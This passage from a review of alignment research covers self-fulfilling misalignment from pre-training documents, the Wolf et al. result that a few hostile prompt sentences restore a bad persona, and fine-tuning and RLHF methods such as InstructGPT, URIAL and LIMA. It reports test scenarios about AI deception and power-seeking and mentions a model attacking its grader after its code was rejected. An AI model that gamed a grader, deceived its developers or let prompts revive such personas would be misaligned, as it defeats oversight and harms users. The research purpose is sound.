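| Misaligned AI | Extra final stage | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Aligned AI | Extra final stage | 0.9% | 15.2% |

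The documents about misaligned AI that were added late in training are the best evidence here for self-fulfilling misalignment. They raised the base model's rate of misaligned answers well above chance, including on the held-out scenarios, where it reached 60% and 68%. After post-training, the models trained on these documents were still about ten points worse than the unfiltered model.

The aligned-AI documents also had a lasting effect. After identical post-training, the model trained on them throughout was 22 points better than the unfiltered model. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, their misalignment rates were 9.3% and 33.5%, respectively.

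Documents added late in training changed the base models most, but post-training undid more of the change. Tice and colleagues conclude that adding documents only in midtraining gives most of the benefit, which was true of the base models but depended on the prompt after post-training. Without a system prompt, the midtraining documents gave about half the improvement of documents added throughout, and with the prompt about honesty and harmlessness they gave about four-fifths. The extra final stage gave at least nine-tenths of the improvement in both cases. A developer could therefore try this method on an existing base model without repeating months of pre-training.

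The strangest result came from the model trained on misaligned-AI documents throughout. It had the highest misalignment rate of the four main base models, but after post-training its rate was eight points lower than the unfiltered model's. Tice and colleagues point to the 4chan experiment, in which a model trained on more toxic text was easier to detoxify. Perhaps a model is easier to train away from misaligned behaviour if it represents that behaviour clearly. But the models trained on similar documents late in the process did not benefit in this way. The first model's misalignment rate had also begun to fall early in midtraining, before any post-training, even though the proportion of misaligned-AI documents in its training data had not changed. The researchers found no configuration error that would obviously explain this, and they have no clear explanation.

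They also checked whether further training would bring the original tendencies back. After another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the models mostly kept the rates they had at the end of post-training. The aligned-AI documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misaligned in general. All four main models gave extreme answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice.

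### The cost in ability

Across seven tests of general ability, the unfiltered model averaged 49% after post-training, the model trained on aligned-AI documents throughout averaged 45%, and the two late versions averaged 47%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the model trained on the documents throughout scored 55%, compared with 66% for the unfiltered model, but it followed precise instructions equally well.

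Some of this loss may be chance variation between training runs. When the researchers added the same documents to filtered text, the PIQA score did not fall, but the score on school mathematics problems dropped from 35% to 24%. It is hard to see why filtering would protect one skill and harm the other. A four-point loss would still matter to a company competing on such tests. Tice and colleagues hope that better mixtures of documents will avoid it.

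### Did the models learn values or learn the test?

The researchers wrote the documents from the test scenarios, so a model could lower its score by repeating what the AI did in a similar story. The held-out scenarios rule out the simplest form of this, because the rate fell from 40% to 6% on them even though they had no matching documents.

They don't rule out that the model learned a broader rule. The same language model wrote both sets of scenarios, in the same format and on many of the same themes, such as deception, power and resistance to being changed. In nearly all of the published examples, the aligned action is to be open with the developers or accept their control. A model could learn from the documents that an AI in a story about AI safety makes that choice, and then choose the same way in any scenario written in that style. Its choices in these scenarios may therefore not show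 how it would behave in an ordinary task.

Other results suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of fictional stories with admirable AI characters, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero an AI companion. These worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers acknowledge that the main reason may be that the targeted documents were more similar to the test, though they also note that novels are mostly plot and scenery. On a personality test, the base model trained on aligned-AI documents scored lower for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but most of the differences disappeared after post-training. Traits such as openness and extraversion hardly differed between models.

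The two-way choice is another limitation. Tice and colleagues gave the scenarios to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. When told to answer as a misaligned AI would, it chose that action 99% of the time. This confirms that the scenarios have a clear right answer, but it also shows that a capable model can easily tell which answer its developers want and could therefore score well without having good intentions. The researchers' own models were too weak for more realistic tests.

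They also trained each version only once, at about $35,000 per model. Their error bars show how much the answers varied with the wording of the prompt, not how much a second training run would differ, so the six-point rise from the misaligned-AI documents and the odd result after post-training are uncertain. The benefit of the aligned-AI documents is much better supported, because it appeared in all six base models that received them, on filtered and unfiltered text and at three stages. None of the six made misaligned choices more than 10% of the time.

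### Is pre-training a minor influence?

Soon after Hu and colleagues published their results, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, warned that publishing descriptions of dangerous AI behaviour could make that behaviour more likely. The AI Futures Project had an interest in this question because it produced *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about misaligned AI that Tice and colleagues later used as a source for some of their test questions. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group argues that pre-training is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and that post-training matters much more.

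Its main example is Claude, which behaves much more like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be than like a robot from a film. Claude also appears to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about. The group expects post-training to matter even more as companies spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning, though it knows of no formal argument linking a stage's share of computing power to its share of influence over values.

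The AI Futures Project also points out that Hu and colleagues concentrated their documents at the end of pre-training, and that simple post-training removed most of the effect. The animal-compassion study supports the second point, because a few thousand unrelated examples erased its documents' advantage on ANIMA.

The results from Tice and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it. When a prompt told the unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant, post-training lowered its misalignment rate only from 45% to 41%. Adding documents about aligned AI to pre-training lowered the base model's rate to 9%, and with the same prompt the rate was still only 12% after post-training. In this experiment, the added documents were 1% of the pre-training text but influenced the answers more than millions of post-training examples did.

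However, the post-training did not target the behaviour in the test. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic text and dangerous requests, not AI systems that deceive their developers or seek power. It also left out reinforcement learning, the stage that the AI Futures Project considers increasingly important. Tice and colleagues borrowed most of their post-training from OLMo 3, an open model of similar size. With the same prompt, OLMo 3 made misaligned choices 14% of the time, and its predecessor OLMo 2 did so 13% of the time. Neither was trained on the aligned-AI documents. Both are stronger models with different pre-training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it shows that a model can reach a similar score without those documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that little of the documents' effect carried over to realistic tests of a larger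 model after reinforcement learning.

The objection is therefore too broad if applied to all pre-training text. Text about AI can strongly influence behaviour that post-training doesn't address. There is weaker evidence that this influence would survive the extensive, targeted post-training that commercial assistants receive.

The AI Futures Project has a stronger case on whether people should stop writing about dangerous AI. It calls any single piece of writing "a drop in the ocean". An essay of 10,000 tokens would be one part in 50 million of the web text that Tice and colleagues used, while their synthetic documents contained as much text as about half a million such essays. Turner also added a note to the 2025 essay clarifying that pessimists should keep sharing their views and that developers should change the training instead.

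The AI Futures Project thinks the hypothesis could be good news, since a developer could use the same mechanism by training a model on a million stories about AI systems that cooperate with people. Tice and colleagues' results partly support this. Their documents about aligned AI outweighed all the web text about AI without that text being deleted, but stories with admirable AI characters had much less effect than documents about the particular choices in the test.

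## Why does choosing the data leave a gap?

Filtering, rewriting and annotating web text can all make a base model less harmful, but developers still fine-tune it before releasing it as an assistant. The three main arguments for why this is necessary are that predicting text is a different task from helping someone, that a prompt can bring back behaviour that is rare in the training data, and that a corpus full of disagreement doesn't settle whose values a model should follow. Still, a few pages of examples can make many base models act like decent assistants, so pre-training must supply a good deal of what an assistant needs.

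### Predicting text and helping people

A base model that receives a question may repeat it, add more questions, supply background or answer it badly. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists these behaviors and describes them as unsurprising, because nobody trained the models to respond to users. Training on cleaner pages would not remove these behaviors, just as it would not have fixed GPT-3's reply to the moon-landing request.

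Imitating honest people can even make a model say false things. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that implies it can book a flight, which would be true if a human assistant wrote it. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that was running a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Filtering falsehoods out of the training data would not remove the text behind such claims, because it was true of the people who wrote it. That Claude model had also been through post-training, so fine-tuning doesn't always fix the problem.

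Training a model to be a good assistant makes it worse at predicting how people behave. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and that the gap widened from one generation of Qwen models to the next.

### Bringing back a rare persona

The earlier toy model mixed careful writers, with a weight of 0.8, and abusive writers, with a weight of 0.2. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the abusive writers' text. Their share of what remains is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%, and the rate of unprompted insults falls from 10.8% to 2.2%. But a hostile sentence in the prompt still multiplies the odds of an abusive writer by about 9.3, as it did before:

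| Training text | No prompt | One hostile sentence | Two hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 10.8% | 35.3% | 47.8% |
| 90% of abusive text removed | 2.2% | 10.3% | 34.6% |

The filter divides the odds by ten and each hostile sentence multiplies them by more than nine, so one hostile sentence brings the filtered model almost back to where the unfiltered model started. A second sentence, if it counts as independent evidence, brings it close to the unfiltered model's rate after one sentence. A hostile user therefore needs about one extra sentence to offset the filter.

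Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this. They split the model's distribution over text into a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A scoring function rates the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem makes three assumptions:

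- The weight α is greater than zero.
- After any prompt, the bad component's average score is no higher than γ, a negative number.
- In text from the bad component, each further sentence favours that component over the good one by more than β on average, measured in log odds, however much text came before it.

Then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most:

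(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour ten times rarer adds only 2.3/β sentences to the prompt. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Llama models that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, those values give a prompt of one to seven sentences, even though a log 1/α of 30 means the bad component has a weight of about one in ten trillion.

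They also tested the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. About three sentences were enough to make the model disagreeable, and a standard prompt asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. They had no way to extract a real component from the model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly.

The first assumption is easy to accept for abuse, because no practical filter removes all of it. The third is more demanding, because real writers don't fall into two clean groups. The guarantee also weakens if a long prompt stops providing new evidence about who wrote it. The theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that a user would find it. If a filter removes every writer who knows a dangerous procedure, a prompt has no such component to bring back, which is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' success in removing biological knowledge.

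This argument explains why a filtered base model remains easy to misuse, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning would do better. Wolf and colleagues wrote mainly about models already trained with RLHF, and in their tests β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring back. An assistant does have one advantage in conversation, because each polite refusal becomes part of the text it is continuing and counts as evidence for the careful persona. The user then has to write more to outweigh it.

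### Whose values should win?

Suppose 60% of the people who write about a moral question take one side and 40% take the other. A model that predicts their writing perfectly will give both answers in those proportions, or lean towards one side if the prompt resembles that side's writing. This reflects the disagreement accurately, but an assistant sometimes has to choose, as when a user asks for help reading a partner's private messages and it must either help or decline.

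Askell and colleagues point out that what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures, and depends on who is using the assistant, when and where. Helping the user can also conflict with protecting others. They conclude that whoever deploys an AI has to take responsibility for how they define alignment.

The web does contain some judgments of text, such as votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and editors' reversals of vandalism on Wikipedia. Askell and colleagues trained models on these to predict which of two texts people prefer. The models then needed fewer purpose-made comparisons to learn a new set of preferences. But votes record what the regular users of one site liked, and those users might dislike a correct answer or enjoy a cruel joke.

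A developer can also write its choice into the training text, as Minder and colleagues did with their constitution. So this argument shows that somebody has to make the choice, but not that it has to wait until after pre-training. Developers who filter data have already made part of it, sometimes unintentionally, as when C4's blocklist removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

### Prompting a base model into good behaviour

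If good behaviour is already in the base model, a prompt should be able to bring it out without changing any parameters. Askell and colleagues tried this with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, and none of the conversations includes the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

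Researchers tested a prompt on models with up to 52 billion parameters. On about 200 pairs of responses, it made the models better at picking the more helpful, honest or harmless one. Harmlessness improved even though the prompt never demonstrated it. The models seem to have inferred what sort of character was speaking and what else that character would do. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall with model size when the prompt was used. The prompt confused small models and made them worse at programming, but it made the two largest better.

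Askell and colleagues also made the effect permanent with a method they call context distillation. They fine-tuned each model to behave without the prompt C as the original model p₀ behaved with it:

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, X is ordinary text, and θ is the new model's parameters. The new behaviour comes only from the original model's response to the prompt. Human judges preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

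Lin and colleagues achieved a similar effect with a much shorter prompt, called URIAL. It has a set of rules and three sample answers, and takes up 1,011 tokens. One of the samples answers a question about torturing a friend by explaining the ethical problem and offering constructive advice. They compared it with official fine-tuned models on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones, using OpenAI models to score the answers from 1 to 5:

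| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Llama 2 7B | RLHF | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | Simple template | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B | URIAL, three examples | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B | RLHF | 4.50 | 5.00 |

With three examples, the larger model scored nearly as high on safety as the RLHF version and higher on helpfulness. But the test used a fixed set of harmful requests, so it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined user who writes a long prompt to undo the examples.

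Later tests were less favourable to URIAL. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and each answer is scored out of 10. On the first answer, fine-tuned models scored higher than base models using URIAL in all but two cases, both involving models from the original URIAL study. The gap was usually wider on the follow-up. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 and then 5.04 with URIAL, while the finished GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Part of the reason is that URIAL's examples have only one turn. Adding a second turn to them raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the fine-tuned version. Adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

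They also found that URIAL contributed less than it had seemed to. With the same settings, which always take the most probable token and discourage repetition, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 7.00 on the first question with URIAL and 6.61 with no examples. Its answers got much worse when it sampled freely from its probabilities, while the fine-tuned version did well under any settings. Fine-tuning therefore makes good answers more likely and less dependent on how tokens are chosen.

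### Does pre-training do most of the work?

Some writers conclude that most of a model's alignment comes from pre-training. The Cosmos Institute essay *Alignment By Default?* argues that a model can't learn language without learning norms. To predict what follows a promise, an accusation or an excuse, it has to represent what people owe each other. Pre-training therefore gives the model a "normative prior", a rough sense of how people behave and what they consider reasonable, and post-training selects from it.

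On this view, even AI models' failures look human. The essay mentions Mythos, an Anthropic model that tried to attack the model grading its code after its submission was rejected, and compares this to a professional cutting corners under pressure. This is weak evidence for the view, because a model trained to earn high scores could learn to attack a grader without any human example to copy.

The networks' internal activations provide better evidence. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied copies of OLMo 3 7B saved at different points in its training. They had each copy write as an evil character and as a harmless one, then calculated the difference between its average activations in the two cases. Adding this difference, which acts as a direction for evil, to the model's activations made its text more evil. The method worked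 on a copy that had completed only 0.22% of pre-training, and the direction found in that copy also worked on the finished assistant. Post-training had evidently kept that part of the model instead of building a new one. This supports the selection view but doesn't show that the prior is good. The evil direction reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

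The Cosmos Institute essay acknowledges the objection that an actor who can play both a saint and a villain is not thereby a saint. It replies that a model with this range has learned the structure that makes post-training work. This is fair, but it is a narrower claim than alignment by default. The essay also predicts that alignment should deepen as models grow. In the URIAL tests, however, the 70-billion-parameter model was no safer than the 7-billion-parameter one without examples, though it was much safer with them. The toxicity results from Askell and colleagues follow the same pattern. Greater size seems to make a model easier to steer towards good behaviour, but it doesn't seem to make good behaviour the default.

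How much pre-training appears to contribute to a chat model's behavior also depends on the measure. Lin and colleagues compared each token in answers from the chat version of Llama 2 7B with the base model's predictions at the same point. The token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the large differences were in words of style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry". They take this as strong support for the hypothesis, from an earlier study called LIMA, that alignment training is superficial. But the base model was always continuing text that the chat model had begun, and the two differed most in the first few tokens. A 200-token answer would still contain about 45 differences, and a single "sorry" at the start can determine whether a harmful request gets an answer. Measured by matching tokens, pre-training accounts for most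 of the chat model's output, but the same base model scored 1.57 for safety on its own and 5.00 after RLHF.

Marks and colleagues note that some traits developers want in an AI are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off or an ability to work well with many copies of itself. Developers may have to write characters with these traits before post-training can select them. It is also unclear whether post-training only selects from what a model learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

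### Assistant dialogue from the start

A developer could try to remove the mismatch between prediction and assistance by pre-training only on questions and answers. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch did this in *FineInstructions* (2026) with 1.8-billion-parameter models. They turned about 18 million real queries from forums, search engines and chatbots into templates, matched the templates to web documents, and had a language model fill in the templates and answer the resulting questions. At least 80% of each answer had to come directly from the document. They then trained one model on these pairs and another on the original documents, using the same number of tokens.

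After training on 300 billion tokens, the model trained on pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a collection of questions from other tests, while the ordinary model scored 24.0%. On open-ended requests, a judge model rated the pair-trained model's answers better 63.6% of the time. So the right data can narrow the mismatch considerably without a separate fine-tuning stage.

But Patel and colleagues describe their method as supervised instruction-tuning at the scale of pre-training, and the pairs are the same kind of data that supervised fine-tuning uses. The models that generated the pairs were built from fine-tuned assistants in the Llama family, and another model trained as a judge discarded the weaker answers. Much of the fine-tuning had therefore moved to an earlier stage, and some of it took place in other models.

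The experiment also doesn't show whether such a model would be harmless. Patel and colleagues removed harmful queries before making the templates, and they tested the quality of the model's answers but not their safety. To teach such a model to refuse, a developer would have to decide which requests it should refuse and add examples of refusals.

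## How do fine-tuning and RLHF narrow the gap?

In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues kept GPT-3's architecture and trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT followed instructions much better than GPT-3 and made up fewer facts. Its results on abusive language were mixed, and Anthropic soon tried training for harmlessness as a separate goal.

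### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

The work began with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, nearly 90% of which they had also written, and GPT-3 trained on these answers for 16 passes. From the second pass on, it got worse at predicting labellers' answers that it had not seen, but human raters liked its own answers more as training continued.

Next, Ouyang and colleagues built a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Every pair within a ranking counts as a comparison, so one prompt yields between six and 36 of them, less any ties. The reward model is a language model with six billion parameters that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x,y). Its training minimises this loss, averaged over the comparisons:

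loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the answer the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If two answers score the same, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that the labeller will prefer either one. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. With a one-point lead, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the labeller picks the other. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the researchers shifted the whole scale to give the labellers' own demonstrations an average score of zero.

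The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that customers had submitted, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the parameters to increase this quantity:

E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(pre-training text)]

The model in training is π, and π_SFT is the model from the supervised stage. The β term penalises answers that have become much more likely than under π_SFT. Averaged over the model's answers, it is β times the KL divergence between the two models. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. The γ term rewards the model for predicting pre-training text, which helps preserve its other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

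Fine-tuning and RLHF took far less computing than pre-training. For the largest model, the supervised stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning version took 60, while pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen applicants, it had them flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Almost all the prompts were in English.

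The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model was therefore about as good at predicting a labeller's choice as another labeller would have been. But OpenAI collected only one labeller's judgement for most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where people disagreed, and a reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent two groups with opposing preferences.

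Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this aligns the model with these labellers, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers whose prompts OpenAI used, rather than with human values in general. OpenAI had admitted many of those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

While producing training data, labellers were instructed to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, which shaped the results. For the final evaluation, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to decline requests involved hard design decisions, which they left for later. The model also got little practice with sensitive content, which appeared in only 0.9% of the demonstration prompts.

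### How InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. The test prompts came from people who had been using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were much the same on prompts customers had written for GPT-3. The second group of labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

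Supervised fine-tuning accounted for part of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added a good deal more. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time.

The models also made things up less often. The rate in tasks such as summarising was 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, but the smallest InstructGPT scored slightly below a GPT-3 of the same size. Labellers had preferred this small model to the full GPT-3, so their approval is an unreliable guide to truthfulness.

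InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to continue a passage respectfully. It was about as toxic as GPT-3 without that instruction, and much more toxic when told to be toxic. Human raters confirmed the first two results, which the researchers had obtained with Perspective API. This training had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually do what a user asks, even if it could cause harm.

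InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two sets of paired sentences that test for stereotypes. An unbiased model should assign the same probability to both sentences in a pair. When InstructGPT was told to be respectful, its probabilities were less equal, but there was no clear pattern in which sentences it favoured. It may simply have become more certain of its choices, whether or not they matched a stereotype.

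Some faults came from the feedback itself. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. The labellers were told to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the researchers suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Few training prompts contained a false assumption, so the model had little chance to learn to challenge one.

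Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some tasks, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Scores fell on reading comprehension, choosing sensible endings to passages, and translating from French. Mixing pre-training text into the training reduced all of these losses. The model then did better than GPT-3 on passage endings but still lagged behind it on translation and two reading tests. Increasing β worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

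What the models learned carried over to tasks with few examples in the fine-tuning data. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and often followed requests in French, though it sometimes replied in English. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 responded with more story prompts, much as it had with the moon landing request.

### Why the starting model still matters

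A short piece of mathematics shows what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does to a base model. Leave out the pre-training term and write π_base for whichever model the penalty measures from, which in InstructGPT's case was the supervised one. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_base)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best possible π has a simple form, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a proof of a few lines with β written out. Define a new distribution:

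π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

The number Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β log π*(y|x) − β log π_base(y|x) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the terms in π_base and leaves:

J(π) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

The second term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest when π equals π*. In other words:

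π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An answer's final probability depends on both how much people like it and how likely the base model was to give it.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, a harmful one with a reward of 0, an evasive one with a reward of 1 and a good one with a reward of 3, and that β is 1. The table compares two base models that differ mainly in how often they give the good answer:

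| Answer | Reward | Multiplier | First model, before and after | Second model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 1.0 | 60% → 17.5% | 69% → 40.4% |
| Evasive | 1 | 2.7 | 30% → 23.8% | 30% → 47.8% |
| Good | 3 | 20.1 | 10% → 58.7% | 1% → 11.8% |

The same reward model and the same penalty produce a good answer 59% of the time from one starting point and 12% of the time from the other. The second model still gives the harmful answer two times out of five. An answer that is ten times rarer at the start needs an extra 2.3 points of reward (the natural logarithm of 10, times β) to receive the same weight. Filtering, rewriting or adding pre-training documents can therefore help even if the developer plans to use RLHF, as long as this makes good answers more likely at the start. Supervised fine-tuning can help in the same way, which is one reason to do it before RLHF.

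A smaller β weakens the base model's influence. With β at 0.5, the second model would give the good answer 58% of the time. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds over another by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. If training had reached the optimum, it would have removed almost all differences between base models.

Training stops well short of that. InstructGPT made about 256,000 attempts at 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. In eight attempts, a model that gives a good answer 10% of the time has a 57% chance of producing at least one. For a model that gives one 1% of the time, the chance is 8%, and PPO can't directly reinforce an answer the model never gives. Lessons from one prompt carry over to others, so the disadvantage is smaller than these figures suggest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit KL penalties often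 make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance, and that standard PPO already limits the size of each step. The base model's influence on the finished assistant may come as much from short training as from the penalty.

The formula also depends on the rewards being right. If the reward model gives an evasive answer 3 points and a good one 1, the same process will produce an evasive assistant. Reward models are themselves fine-tuned language models, so they can inherit values from their own base models.

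### How far can examples alone go?

Reinforcement learning is harder to run than supervised fine-tuning, and some researchers have asked whether a few good examples would do. Solaiman and Dennison tested this before InstructGPT in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), fine-tuning GPT-3 models of several sizes on just 80 questions and answers. They chose eight sensitive categories and wrote down the position a model should take on each, drawing on American and international human rights law. A professional writer then wrote answers of 40 to 340 words, so the dataset had at most 27,200 words.

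Only ten of the 80 questions targeted categories where GPT-3 had done badly. One was "What makes a person beautiful?", and the answer was that standards of beauty vary between people, cultures and generations. The other 70 questions covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, including why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned a second set of models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to check that the chosen values mattered, and not just the good writing. They then asked all the models new questions on the eight categories. Three people, who did not know which model had produced which answer, rated how well each answer matched the intended position. The models trained on the 80 answers scored significantly higher in every category, and the ratings rose with model size. These models also had lower toxicity scores. The book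 and Wikipedia models generally scored between them and the original models, so good writing helped a little, but less than the targeted answers. On most tests of general ability, the largest model trained on the 80 answers stayed within one percentage point of the original.

Word associations improved less evenly. Fine-tuning changed the largest model's most common descriptive word for "Muslim" from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", while smaller fine-tuned models still produced "Terrorism". The test questions resembled the training questions in format and subject, and PALMS didn't test how the models respond to people trying to provoke abusive answers. Its results show that a very small dataset can change how a model answers sincere questions on chosen topics.

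Two years later, *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. It made a bolder claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pre-training, and that alignment then teaches it which style and format to use with people. The token-by-token comparison of chat and base models later seemed to support this hypothesis.

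Human judges generally preferred LIMA's answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which had trained on 52 times as many examples, and, by a smaller margin, to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA's answers were at least as good as those of Google's Bard 58% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude generally gave better answers than LIMA, although GPT-4, used as a judge, rated LIMA's answer above its own 19% of the time.

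LIMA did less well on safety. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten written with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the harmful purpose was implicit. Ten prompts are too few to establish a rate, but the four unsafe responses show that LIMA had not learned to be harmless, even if its style was good.

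LIMA and DaVinci003 had different base models as well as different fine-tuning, so LIMA's better results don't show that RLHF is unnecessary. Ouyang and colleagues compared the methods on the same base model, and reinforcement learning clearly did better. Their experiments do support LIMA's emphasis on choosing examples well. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. In comparisons with the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations, labellers preferred the resulting models less than 30% of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification, whereas more than half of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

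Calling a change "superficial" can mean that it needs few examples or that it is easy to undo. PALMS and LIMA are good evidence that many changes need few examples, but neither study tested how easily those changes could be undone. The formula for RLHF does not show whether the changes it makes are superficial either. It describes a reweighting of answers the base model could already give, but a language model gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so a large enough reward could make an extremely rare answer the usual one.

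### Harmlessness as a separate goal

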